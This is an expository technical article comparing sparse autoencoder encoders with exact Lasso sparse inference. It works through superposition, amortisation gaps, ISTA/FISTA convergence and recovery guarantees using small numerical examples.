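# Amortised and exact sparse inference in sparse autoencoders: what the encoder approximates and where it errs

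## What do a sparse autoencoder and the Lasso each compute?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal numbers of a larger network, usually a language model, to break those numbers into parts that a person can understand. It is one of the main tools of interpretability, the field that studies what trained networks compute. SAEs build on sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced in 1996 in work on vision. Sparse coding describes a signal as a weighted sum of a few elements from a large set. It traditionally finds the weights by solving an optimisation problem for each signal, most often the Lasso, while an SAE computes them with a single fixed formula. Even with the same set of elements, the two methods can give different weights for the same signal, and people read those weights as a list of the concepts present in the network at that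 moment.

### More features than dimensions

Here, a sparse autoencoder and the Lasso both start from an activation, the vector y of numbers that a network holds at one layer for one token (a word or a piece of one). In Pythia-70M, a small open language model, that vector has 512 entries. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept that a network represents, such as "French text" or "mentions a dog", corresponds to a direction in activation space. These concepts are called features. An activation is then roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength.

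A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions must therefore let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using small networks built with the ReLU function (which replaces negative numbers with zero), but said they could not tell how much of this carries over to real networks. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are weaker evidence of superposition than people often assume, because a simple rotation of perfectly orthogonal features also produces such neurons, as Shi, Li and colleagues point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

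Superposition makes activations ambiguous. The dictionary D is the matrix whose columns, called atoms, are the feature directions scaled to length one. An activation is then y = Dh, where the code h lists one coefficient per atom. When there are more atoms than dimensions, infinitely many codes produce the same activation. For example, trained toy models have arranged three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. These three atoms sum to zero, so adding the same number to all three coefficients leaves y unchanged. The codes (2, 1, 0), (3, 2, 1) and (1, 0, −1) therefore all produce the same activation.

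Choosing among these codes requires another criterion, usually sparsity. We assume that only a few features are active on any one input and prefer codes with few nonzero coefficients. This eliminates (3, 2, 1) but not (1, 0, −1), which has two nonzero coefficients, the same number as (2, 1, 0). For codes with at most k nonzero coefficients to be unique, any 2k atoms must be linearly independent. The three atoms in the plane meet this condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2.

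Larger dictionaries can do much better. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, shows that suitably random dictionaries of n atoms, with k active at once, keep sparse codes distinct when the number of dimensions grows roughly like k log(n/k). In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) estimate that with a million features and a hundred active at once, about 920 dimensions suffice for a nonlinear recovery method, while a purely linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,096, which may well be enough for nonlinear recovery but not for a linear readout.

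### A formula against an optimisation problem

An SAE reads it out in two steps and then checks the result by rebuilding the activation:

scores = Wy + c

h = σ(scores)

ŷ = Dh + b

The first two lines are the encoder. It uses a matrix W and a bias vector c to compute an encoder score for each latent (one unit of the SAE), then applies a selection rule σ to turn the scores into coefficients. The ReLU rule keeps the positive scores, JumpReLU keeps those above a threshold that training sets separately for each latent, and TopK keeps the k largest. The third line is the linear decoder, which sums the atoms, weighted by the code, and adds a bias b. A feature is a concept that the network represents, and a latent may not match one.

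Training adjusts W, c, D and b all at once, over a very large number of activations, to make the following loss small on average:

½‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute coefficients, multiplied by a number λ (lambda) that sets how strongly training favours sparse codes. Many papers leave out the ½, which only rescales λ. The atoms must keep unit length, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the atoms longer and the coefficients smaller. This is the original ReLU design. JumpReLU SAEs instead penalise the number of nonzero coefficients, L0, and TopK SAEs fix that number.

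Now the Lasso, which *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* (2019) credits to Tibshirani's work of 1996. The SAE's bias b only shifts the activation, so subtract it first and let y stand for what is left. The exact code h* is then the h that minimises

F(h) = ½‖y − Dh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

This is the same expression as the SAE's loss, but in the Lasso only h varies, while the activation, the dictionary and λ stay fixed. An iterative algorithm such as ISTA or FISTA searches for the h that minimises the expression for one activation, then starts again for the next.

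| | Sparse autoencoder | Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| Activation y | input | input |
| Dictionary D | learned, together with the encoder | taken as given |
| Encoder weights W, bias c | learned, together with D | none |
| Penalty weight λ | matters during training only | part of every solve |
| Code h | output of a formula | the unknown, found anew for each y |
| Sign of the coefficients | zero or positive | either, unless one adds a constraint |

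As the last row shows, classical sparse coding allows negative coefficients, so a single atom can represent both ends of an axis. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of "pressure too high" and "pressure too low", which a standard SAE has to split across two latents. When comparing an SAE's code with a Lasso code, one has to decide whether the Lasso may use negative coefficients. This choice can change the result a lot, as the three-atom example further on shows.

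The Lasso finds codes for a dictionary it is given. Full sparse coding also learns the dictionary, by alternating between solving for the codes with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the codes fixed. The first step is sparse inference (finding the code for a given activation and given atoms), and the second is dictionary learning (finding the atoms). An SAE does both in one network, but the two can be separated. In a section of Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Lewis Smith argued against treating the encoder and decoder as two halves of one operation, a habit that the mirrored shapes of W and D encourage. A trained decoder is just a dictionary, so one can discard the encoder, keep the atoms, and compute the coefficients with any sparse inference method. Smith called this inference-time optimisation and used it mainly to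 judge dictionaries separately from their encoders.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, split the problem further, using artificial data with known codes and a known dictionary. In one setting, they trained encoders directly on the true codes, which tests only the encoder. In another, they supplied the true dictionary and compared ways of inferring codes with it. In the third, the methods had to infer the codes and learn the dictionary, as SAEs do in practice. When an SAE does badly in the third setting, that result alone does not show which of these two tasks went wrong.

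### Amortised inference

Computing the code with one trained function, instead of running a new optimisation for each activation, is an example of amortised inference. The term comes from variational inference, a family of statistical methods that fit an approximate probability distribution to the hidden variables behind each observation. The amortised version fits one shared function that maps any observation to its distribution, which spreads the computation needed for fitting over the whole dataset.

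Sparse coding can be treated as probabilistic inference. If one assumes Gaussian noise and a prior that favours small coefficients, the Lasso solution is the most probable code given the activation. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes SAE training as an amortised version of that estimate.

The encoder's advantage is speed. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives an example in which a trained encoder handled a batch of 1,024 inference problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. That example is a variational autoencoder on images of digits, so the ratio won't transfer to SAEs, but an SAE encoder also saves time by replacing a separate optimisation for each input with one forward pass.

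Using one shared function for all data points can reduce accuracy. Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, show that a shared function can never do better than separate fits on the objective both minimise, and that it matches them only if it gives the best answer for every data point. They identify two reasons it may fall short. No such function may exist, because two identical observations can need different answers. Or one may exist, but the family of functions being trained is too simple to contain it.

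For the Lasso, the only concern is that the encoder's family of functions may be too simple. Leaving aside ties between codes, h* depends only on y once D and λ are fixed, so a perfect encoder exists in principle. But O'Neill and colleagues prove that a linear map followed by a selection rule cannot recover every sparse code, even when recovery is possible.

*Learned Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2017) includes two ways to train an amortised encoder. The first is to solve the sparse coding problem exactly for many inputs and train the network to reproduce those solutions. The second is to train the network to minimise the objective directly. An SAE uses the second method, with the dictionary changing as the encoder trains, so the encoder is never trained on exact codes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues stress that this leaves it free to settle on any mapping that reconstructs the training data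 well, including shortcuts that rely on which features tend to occur together.

### Three ways to measure the gap

The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code, ĥ, and the code found by per-input optimisation. Researchers measure this difference using at least three quantities.

- **Excess objective**: F(ĥ) − F(h*). It is never negative, provided the Lasso may use every code the encoder can produce. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured the gap this way for variational autoencoders, with their own objective in place of F.
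- **Distance between codes**: ‖ĥ − h*‖, or some comparison of the two supports (the sets of atoms with nonzero coefficients).
- **Difference in recovery of the true features**: how well h* matches the true code, minus how well ĥ does. The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). One pairs each true feature with a learned latent so that the pairs agree as well as possible, then averages the absolute correlations over the pairs; 1 is perfect. This needs data whose true features are known, so in practice it needs synthetic data, and nothing stops the difference from being negative.

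These measures can disagree, even in realistic cases. Amos shows two predictions at the same distance from the exact solution whose objective values are far apart, since some directions away from the minimum are steep and others nearly flat. The objective has a very flat direction when two dictionary atoms are almost identical, because moving a coefficient of 1 from one atom to the other changes the code by a Euclidean distance of about 1.4 but barely changes the reconstruction. MCC ignores scale, so an encoder that returned every coefficient at half its correct value would score the same as one that returned the correct values, though its objective would be much worse.

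The three atoms in the plane show how much the measures can differ. Suppose the true code is (2, 1, 0), λ is 0.1, and the encoder uses the atoms themselves as its weights, with no bias and the ReLU rule. This is the simplest possible encoder, and a trained one has more freedom. Distance from the true code replaces MCC as the measure of recovery here, because MCC needs many inputs.

| Code | Coefficients | Objective F | Distance from the true code |
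|---|---|---|---|
| True code | (2, 1, 0) | 0.30 | 0 |
| Simple encoder | (1.5, 0, 0) | 0.53 | 1.12 |
| Lasso, either sign | (0.93, 0, −0.93) | 0.19 | 1.73 |
| Lasso, non-negative only | (1.8, 0.8, 0) | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The encoder finds one of the two active features and misses the other, and its code has the highest value of the objective F among the four. The ordinary Lasso has the lowest F, lower even than the true code, but its solution is further from the true code than the encoder's. It also misses the second feature, and it adds a third that is inactive. When its coefficients are constrained to be nonnegative, the Lasso finds the right support, but both coefficients are slightly too small because the penalty shrinks them.

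The example exaggerates, because two active features out of three is far too many for any recovery guarantee. Still, *Learned Greedy Method (LGM)* (2020) notes that the code that exactly minimises the Lasso objective is not necessarily the sparsest one that fits. How close the two are depends on the dictionary and on how sparse the sought code is.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues found a similar disagreement at larger scale. They took SAEs trained on synthetic data, kept the dictionaries and replaced the encoders with FISTA. Recovery of the true codes hardly improved, which they attribute to the dictionaries, whose atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions. A reported "amortisation gap" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it was measured in the objective, the code or the recovery of true features.

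The exact code may also be the wrong target. Anthropic's researchers chose a simple encoder partly because they worried that a stronger method would find "features" that the network does not use, since it seems implausible that a network runs an iterative solver on its own activations. If later layers can only pick out features with something like a linear map and a nonlinearity, a code that takes hundreds of iterations to find may describe the activation correctly but the network's computation wrongly. According to Shi and colleagues, the researchers who later developed this argument did not test it empirically.

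Two questions remain. The first is how far the encoder's code is from the exact one on real dictionaries, and for which latents and inputs. The second is how that difference affects the conclusions of a person who reads the code as an explanation. In the example above, someone given (1.5, 0, 0) would conclude that only one feature was active and somewhat underestimate its strength. They would also conclude that the second feature had no effect on what the network did next.

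## How is the Lasso code found exactly?

An exact code is useful as a reference only if we can compute it and confirm that it is exact. No single formula gives h* for every activation, but a short test shows whether a proposed code minimises the Lasso objective, and the standard algorithms find a code that passes this test.

### A test for the minimum

Take any code h and call r = y − Dh its residual, the part of the activation that the code leaves unexplained. Now raise coefficient j by a tiny amount ε. The reconstruction term falls by ε times the inner product dⱼ·r (ignoring a term in ε²), and the penalty rises by λε. The objective F therefore changes by ε(λ − dⱼ·r). At the minimum no such change can lower F, which gives two conditions for non-negative codes:

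- If atom j is active (hⱼ > 0), its coefficient could move up or down, so the change must be zero: dⱼ·r = λ.
- If atom j is inactive (hⱼ = 0), its coefficient could only move up, so dⱼ·r ≤ λ.

If coefficients may also be negative, an active atom needs an inner product of λ or −λ, matching the sign of its coefficient, and an inactive atom needs one between −λ and λ. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, and any code that meets them minimises F, as Ryan Tibshirani (2012) recalls in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*. They are sufficient because F is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one.

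Here is a case small enough to work by hand. The activation space has three dimensions, the codes are non-negative, and the dictionary has four atoms:

d1 = (1, 0, 0)

d2 = (0.8, 0.6, 0)

d3 = (0.8, −0.6, 0)

d4 = (0, 0, 1)

Atoms d2 and d3 each have an inner product of 0.8 with d1 and 0.28 with each other, while d4 is orthogonal to all three. Suppose feature 1 is present with strength 1 and feature 4 with strength 0.5, so that y = d1 + 0.5 d4 = (1, 0, 0.5), and let λ be 0.1.

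The exact code is (0.9, 0, 0, 0.4). Its residual is (0.1, 0, 0.1), whose inner products with the four atoms are 0.1, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.1. The code satisfies the optimality conditions because the inner products equal λ = 0.1 for the active atoms d1 and d4 and are smaller for the inactive ones. The true code (1, 0, 0, 0.5) reconstructs y perfectly, but it violates these conditions because every inner product is zero, including those for its active atoms, which should be 0.1. Its objective is 0.15, compared with 0.14 for the exact code.

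The conditions also give the coefficients once the support is known. Write D_S for the active atoms alone and s for the signs of their coefficients (all 1 here). Solving the equality for the active atoms gives the formula that Tibshirani states for a unique solution:

h_S = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹(D_Sᵀy − λs)

This is the ordinary least-squares fit on those atoms, minus a correction proportional to λ. With d1 and d4 active, D_SᵀD_S is the identity matrix, and the formula gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. So the hard part is finding the support. With four atoms, one could try all 16 possible supports, but the number doubles with each atom added.

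### Soft-thresholding

One kind of dictionary needs no search. If all atoms are orthogonal, F splits into a separate problem for each coefficient: minimise ½(cⱼ − hⱼ)² + λ|hⱼ|, where cⱼ = dⱼ·y. The solution moves cⱼ towards zero by λ, and sets it to exactly zero if it was within λ of zero already:

S_λ(c) = c − λ if c > λ; 0 if |c| ≤ λ; c + λ if c < −λ

This function is soft-thresholding, and for non-negative codes it reduces to max(c − λ, 0). Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol (2004), in *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint*, describe this as an almost trivial case of the general problem. (Their threshold is half the penalty weight, because their loss leaves out the ½.)

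Atom d4 is orthogonal to the rest, so soft-thresholding finds its coefficient in one step, as 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. For d1, d2 and d3 it would give 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, and the first coordinate of the reconstruction would be 2.02, whereas that of y is 1. This happens because the three atoms overlap, so soft-thresholding each one separately counts the same part of y three times.

### ISTA

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) gets round the overlap by solving a sequence of easier problems. At the current code hₖ, it replaces the reconstruction term with a simpler function that equals it at hₖ, has the same slope there, and is nowhere below it. That function is the tangent at hₖ plus (L/2)‖h − hₖ‖², where L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. It contains no products of different coefficients, so once the penalty is added back, soft-thresholding minimises the sum exactly. The result is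 the update

hₖ₊₁ = S_{λ/L}( hₖ + (1/L) Dᵀ(y − Dhₖ) )

Each step computes the residual, takes its inner product with every atom, moves each coefficient by the step size 1/L times the inner product for its atom, and then shrinks every coefficient by λ/L. F cannot rise from one step to the next because the simpler function is never below the true one.

In the example, L is 2.28, the sum of the squared first coordinates of the four atoms, and the step size is 1/2.28, about 0.44. The code starts at zero, so the residual is y, whose inner products with the atoms are 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. Subtracting 0.1 from each and dividing by 2.28 gives the first code below.

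| Step | d1 | d2 | d3 | d4 | Objective F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.395 | 0.307 | 0.307 | 0.175 | 0.178 |
| 2 | 0.401 | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.274 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.407 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.329 | 0.155 |
| 10 | 0.450 | 0.272 | 0.272 | 0.399 | 0.151 |
| 40 | 0.635 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.400 | 0.146 |
| 81 | 0.887 | 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.140 |
| Exact | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.140 |

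The first three ISTA steps achieve 97% of the total fall in the objective, but the code still has four active atoms, two of which, d2 and d3, are wrong. ISTA removes them only at step 81. Since d2 + d3 = 1.6 d1, replacing 0.1 of d2 and 0.1 of d3 with 0.16 of d1 leaves the reconstruction unchanged and lowers only the penalty, by 0.004. From the second step on, ISTA makes this exchange at a slow, constant rate, with d1 gaining 0.0062 per step and d2 and d3 each losing 0.0038.

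Tao, Boley and Zhang (2015), in *Local Linear Convergence of ISTA and FISTA on the LASSO Problem*, found the same behaviour in general and called these phases constant-step regimes. On a random problem with 40 atoms in 20 dimensions, ISTA needed 5,351 iterations, nearly 4,000 of them in one such phase, during which the support did not change.

This is a concern for anyone who stops a solver early. At step 10 in the example, the active atoms have inner products of 0.114, 0.091, 0.091 and 0.101 with the residual, whereas the exact code would have 0.1 for each. A stopping rule with a tolerance of 0.015 would accept this code, even though it gives d2 and d3 coefficients of 0.27 each and neither feature is present.

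### FISTA

FISTA, the fast version, keeps the same update but applies it at a different point. Instead of starting each step from the last code, it starts from a point a little further along in the direction of the last move:

zₖ₊₁ = hₖ + ((tₖ − 1)/tₖ₊₁)(hₖ − hₖ₋₁), with t₁ = 1 and tₖ₊₁ = (1 + √(1 + 4tₖ²))/2

The momentum, the factor that multiplies the last move, starts at zero and rises towards 1, so steps grow over a long run of small moves in the same direction. This adds negligible computation, since each step still needs one multiplication by D and one by its transpose.

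Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, proved how much this helps in the worst case. After k steps from a starting code h₀, the excess objective F(hₖ) − F(h*) is at most

L‖h₀ − h*‖² / 2k for ISTA, and 2L‖h₀ − h*‖² / (k + 1)² for FISTA.

In the four-atom example, these bounds imply that ISTA needs at most 1,106 steps to reduce the excess to 0.001, and FISTA at most 66. They actually take 75 and 22. FISTA removes d2 and d3 at step 23, compared with step 81 for ISTA, because momentum speeds up the slow, steady exchange that delays ISTA.

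Momentum can make FISTA overshoot and slow down near the end. In the example, FISTA carries d1 past its target, to about 0.93, before settling at 0.9. Liang, Fadili and Peyré (2015), in *Activity Identification and Local Linear Convergence of Forward–Backward-type methods*, showed that algorithms of this family find the final support after finitely many steps and then converge at a geometric rate. They also showed that FISTA oscillates in this last phase and can be slower than ISTA. Tao and colleagues switched from FISTA to ISTA once the support stopped changing. This took 696 iterations on their 40-atom problem, compared with 1,017 for FISTA alone.

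Beck and Teboulle's bounds both concern the objective, but interpretability researchers use the code itself. In October 2025, two teams independently proved that FISTA's codes converge with the original choice of tₖ, which had been an open question. One team had help from AI. *Understanding FISTA's weak convergence* (Bauschke and Moursi, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. Beck and Teboulle's bound for FISTA already implied convergence when the Lasso has a single solution, because codes whose objective approaches the minimum must then approach that solution.

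### Two other routes

*Least Angle Regression* (Efron, Hastie and colleagues, 2004) presents LARS, an algorithm that finds the exact code without slow convergence. It starts with λ so large that the code is zero, then lowers λ. The coefficients change linearly with λ between changes of support, so the algorithm can jump from one change to the next. In the example, d1 enters at λ = 1 with coefficient 1 − λ, and d4 enters at λ = 0.5 with coefficient 0.5 − λ. The inner products of d2 and d3 with the residual stay at 0.8λ, so neither enters, and at λ = 0.1 the code is (0.9, 0, 0, 0.4).

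That makes LARS a good reference, and *Data-driven configuration tuning of glmnet for balancing accuracy and computational efficiency* (2026) uses it as the ground truth for checking a faster Lasso program. But every jump needs a matrix inverse for the active atoms, and the sequence of supports differs between activations. ISTA and FISTA only multiply by fixed matrices, which a graphics processor can do for thousands of activations at once, so they suit language-model data better.

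The locally competitive algorithm, which Olshausen describes in *Sparse coding via thresholding and local competition in neural circuits*, models how a network of neurons might solve the problem. Each atom has a unit with an internal state, and the unit's output is that state after thresholding. The activation drives each unit, and active units inhibit the others in proportion to the overlap of their atoms. With soft-thresholding, the system's resting states are exactly those that satisfy the KKT conditions.

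### When the solution is unique

The Lasso has either one solution or infinitely many. Tibshirani shows that when it has many, they all give the same reconstruction and the same sum of absolute coefficients, and no two give an atom opposite signs. They can still have different supports. In one of his examples, with ten atoms in five dimensions, two algorithms returned equally good solutions, one with four active atoms and the other with three of those four.

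Non-unique solutions should be rare with a trained dictionary. Tibshirani proves that the solution is unique for every activation and every λ > 0 when the atoms are in general position, which roughly means that no atom or its negative lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through a few of the others. Atoms whose entries are drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy this with probability one. Two identical atoms violate it, because any split of a coefficient between them gives the same objective value. The solution is still unique if the two atoms are only nearly identical, but a slight change in the activation can move weight from one to the other.

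The example's four atoms are also in general position, so their Lasso solution is always unique, though it may not match the true code.

### When the solution is the true code

Strictly, the Lasso code never equals the true one while λ is positive, because the penalty lowers the coefficients. The most one can ask is that it has the right support, and the formula above shows when it does. Suppose y is an exact sum of the atoms in S and that shrinkage pushes none of their coefficients to zero. The residual is then λD_S(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹s, and every atom outside S needs an inner product of at most λ with it. Dividing by λ leaves a condition on the atoms and signs alone:

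|dⱼ·D_S(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹s| ≤ 1 for every atom j outside S

For d1 and d4 the largest value is 0.8, so the Lasso finds them. If the true features are instead d2 and d3, each with strength 1, the value for d1 is 1.25 and the Lasso fails at every λ. The activation is d2 + d3 = (1.6, 0, 0), and at λ = 0.1 the exact code is 1.5 on d1 and zero elsewhere, so it includes an absent feature and misses both present ones. An exhaustive search for the sparsest code would also select only d1, because d1 alone can reproduce the activation.

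Researchers usually want a guarantee for all supports of a given size, and the simplest uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. Take any 2k atoms and tabulate their inner products. The diagonal entries are 1 and the others are at most μ. If (2k − 1)μ is below 1, the diagonal outweighs the rest of each row, which forces the atoms to be linearly independent. Codes with at most k active atoms are then unique, so uniqueness holds whenever

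k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

David Donoho and Michael Elad showed in 2003 that, under the same bound, the true code has the smallest sum of absolute coefficients of all the codes that reproduce y exactly. The Lasso solution approaches this code as λ goes to zero.

The bound is easy to compute but very pessimistic. A single pair of atoms with an inner product of 1/3 or more limits the guarantee to one active atom, even if the thousands of other atoms are well separated. Even an ideal dictionary with many more atoms than dimensions cannot have a coherence much below one over the square root of the dimension. In 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, so the guarantee covers only up to 32 active atoms.

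Compressed sensing gets further with the restricted isometry property. A dictionary has it at order s, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Dh‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖h‖² for every code h with at most s nonzero coefficients.

The dictionary then nearly preserves the lengths of sparse codes. If the property holds at order 2k with δ below 1, two different codes with k active atoms cannot produce the same activation, because they differ by a vector with at most 2k nonzero entries. δ must be smaller for the Lasso to find the right code, and Emmanuel Candès proved in 2008 that δ below about 0.41 is enough.

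For N features with k active, random dictionaries have this property with high probability when the number of dimensions is some constant times k log(N/k). The earlier estimate of 920 used this formula. O'Neill and colleagues note that matrices with Gaussian or random ±1 entries qualify.

A trained dictionary is not random, though, and checking the property would mean examining every set of 2k atoms. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that the plain linear-independence condition is also intractable to verify. They add that these results apply only to finding the code when the dictionary is known and correct. Learning the dictionary from data needs further conditions, mainly that the data contain enough different combinations of active features.

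The four-atom dictionary does badly on all of these measures. Its coherence of 0.8 gives the bound k < 1.125, and because d1, d2 and d3 are linearly dependent, the restricted isometry property fails at order 3 for any δ below 1. Uniqueness is therefore guaranteed only for codes with one active atom. The activation (1, 0, 0.5) has two, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, but the Lasso still finds the correct support.

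### What "exact" leaves open

Even the exact Lasso solution has coefficients that are too small, because the L1 penalty shrinks them. In the example they fall from 1 to 0.9 and from 0.5 to 0.4, losses of 10% and 20%. A feature orthogonal to the others with strength below 0.1 would get a coefficient of zero. The shrinkage also depends on how much the active atoms overlap. If d1 and d2 were the active atoms, each coefficient would shrink by 0.056 instead of 0.1, so adding the same constant back to every coefficient would not correct the code. Refitting the active atoms by least squares recovers the correct code here, (1, 0, 0, 0.5), but only because the Lasso had selected the right atoms.

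The user also chooses λ, which determines which features appear in the code. For the activation in the example, the code is empty if λ is 1 or more, contains only d1 if λ is at least 0.5 but less than 1, and contains both features if λ is smaller. The activation alone does not determine which of these codes is correct. The same problem arises when comparing an SAE with the Lasso, because a TopK SAE has no λ and a JumpReLU SAE's λ multiplies a different penalty. The Lasso's λ therefore has to be set by some rule, such as matching the average L0 of the two codes.

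The L1 penalty is a substitute for L0, the number of active atoms, which is what most people care about. Balas Natarajan proved in 1995 that minimising L0 directly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Trying every support is infeasible, because there are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose a hundred atoms from a million. Natarajan's result concerns the worst dictionaries, and the Lasso can still recover the right support quickly when the restricted isometry property holds with a small enough δ. For other dictionaries, the exact Lasso code can differ from the sparsest code, and matching pursuit, which adds atoms one at a time, may return a code different from both.

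## What does a single encoder pass compute instead?

ISTA finds the exact code by repeating one update many times. The first update has the form of an SAE encoder. Later updates include an extra term, absent from any single encoder pass, that the solver uses to distinguish overlapping features.

### The encoder as one solver step

Start ISTA at h = 0, so that the residual is y, and keep the codes non-negative. The first update is

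h₁ = max( (1/L)Dᵀy − λ/L, 0 )

An SAE with the ReLU rule computes max(Wy + c, 0). This equals one proximal gradient step from zero if W = Dᵀ/L and every entry of c is −λ/L. (If y still includes the SAE's bias b, c also needs the term −Dᵀb/L.) *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the SAE encoder this way, then replaces Dᵀ and the constant with free parameters. Training can adjust these parameters to partly correct the error from stopping after one step.

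The derivation uses a step size of 1. ISTA is guaranteed not to increase the objective only for step sizes up to 1/L, and L is at least the number of atoms divided by the number of dimensions when the atoms have unit length. With eight times as many atoms as dimensions, the guarantee requires a step size of 1/8 or less. This limit matters for an encoder that uses the atoms directly as its rows, but not for a trained encoder, which learns its own scale.

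In the four-atom example, one step of the proper size brings the objective 92% of the way to its minimum, but it leaves all four atoms active, and the coefficients of d1 and d4 are less than half their exact values.

### The missing term

The second update starts from h₁ instead of zero:

h₂ = S_{λ/L}( h₁ + (1/L)Dᵀy − (1/L)DᵀDh₁ )

The last term in the bracket is the important one. Entry j of DᵀDh is the sum of (dⱼ·dᵢ)hᵢ over all atoms i, so each active atom lowers the score of every atom it overlaps with, in proportion to the overlap and to its own coefficient. (If the inner product is negative, it raises the score.)

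Atom d2, for instance, has an inner product of 0.8 with the activation. But in the exact code, d1 is active with coefficient 0.9 and overlaps d2 by 0.8, so it accounts for 0.72 of that. The remaining 0.08 is below λ = 0.1, so d2 stays inactive. Atom d4 doesn't overlap with d1, so d1 has no effect on its score.

At the second step, subtracting DᵀDh₁ from the atoms' inner products with the activation leaves 0.114, 0.091, 0.091 and 0.325, so d4 goes from the lowest score to the highest.

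This is called explaining away. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, illustrate it with wet grass, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. A wet roof is evidence of rain, which makes the sprinkler a less likely cause, even though the grass is just as wet. Their model, BeFOND, has no encoder. It infers each code iteratively, and its latents interact in a similar way. When they removed this interaction in tests on synthetic data, the model recovered the true dictionary less well, and the drop was larger when the features overlapped more.

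A one-pass encoder computes the score of latent j as wⱼ·y + cⱼ, where wⱼ is row j of W, without using any other latent's coefficient. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls such encoders "near-linear" and adds the missing interaction between latents with a learned matrix that multiplies the previous code. This idea goes back to LISTA, a trained version of ISTA.

### The four-atom example in one pass

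If the encoder rows are the atoms themselves, the scores for the activation (1, 0, 0.5) are 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. The selection rule takes only these four numbers as input.

| Selection rule | d1 | d2 | d3 | d4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with bias −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.6 for all | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| TopK, k = 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Exact Lasso code | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

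TopK with k = 3 selects the absent features 2 and 3 and misses feature 4, which is present. No other k helps, because the absent features have higher scores than feature 4, so any k large enough to include it also includes them. The reconstruction also overshoots, as it did with soft-thresholding. Its first coordinate is 2.28, while the activation's is 1. Half the squared error is 0.94, compared with 0.625 for a code with no active features.

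JumpReLU can do better because it learns a separate threshold for each latent. With thresholds of 0.9 for d2 and d3 and 0.3 for the others, it recovers the true code, (1, 0, 0, 0.5). But these thresholds only work if feature 1 has a strength of about 1. At strength 1.2, d2 and d3 score 0.96 and become active. If feature 2 occurs alone with strength 0.85, the 0.9 threshold removes it.

### What training can add

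A trained encoder's rows need not equal the atoms. Suppose the dictionary D contains only d1 and d2, in the plane of the first two coordinates, and that latent 1's row is (1, −1.33) and latent 2's is (0, 1.67). These are the rows of the inverse of D. Each has an inner product of 1 with its own atom and 0 with the other, so the scores always equal the true coefficients, and the encoder needs neither sparsity nor a selection rule.

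Each row of the inverse tilts away from the other atom and is 53 degrees from its own atom (a cosine of 0.6). The rows have length 1.67, longer than the atoms, so they amplify any noise in the activation by up to that factor. The same method works whenever the atoms are linearly independent, which requires no more atoms than dimensions. If there are fewer atoms than dimensions, the pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.

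With more atoms than dimensions, no matrix W can give every atom a score of 1 on its own latent and 0 on the rest. The best row for a latent then depends on which other features are active. Apart from the shrinkage, the coefficients of the exact code come from the matrix (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹D_Sᵀ, which changes with the support S. In the four-atom dictionary, the row for d1 is (1, 0, 0) when d1 is active alone, (1, −1.33, 0) when d2 is active too, and (1, 1.33, 0) when d3 is active instead of d2. The solver in effect uses the row that fits the support it has found, while an encoder uses the same row for latent 1 on every input. The corrections for d2 and d3 point in opposite directions, so if features 2 and 3 are equally common, tilting the row either way helps on some inputs and hurts as much on others.

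The best compromise depends on the training data. A simplified version of the problem shows how. Leave out the selection rule and look for the linear map that predicts the true codes with the smallest mean squared error. This map is

W = CDᵀ(DCDᵀ)⁻¹

where entry (i, j) of C is the average of hᵢhⱼ over the training data. Entries of C are large for features that often occur together, so co-occurrence directly shapes the rows. An SAE is trained on reconstruction error and applies a selection rule after the linear map, so its rows won't match this formula, but the same statistics influence them.

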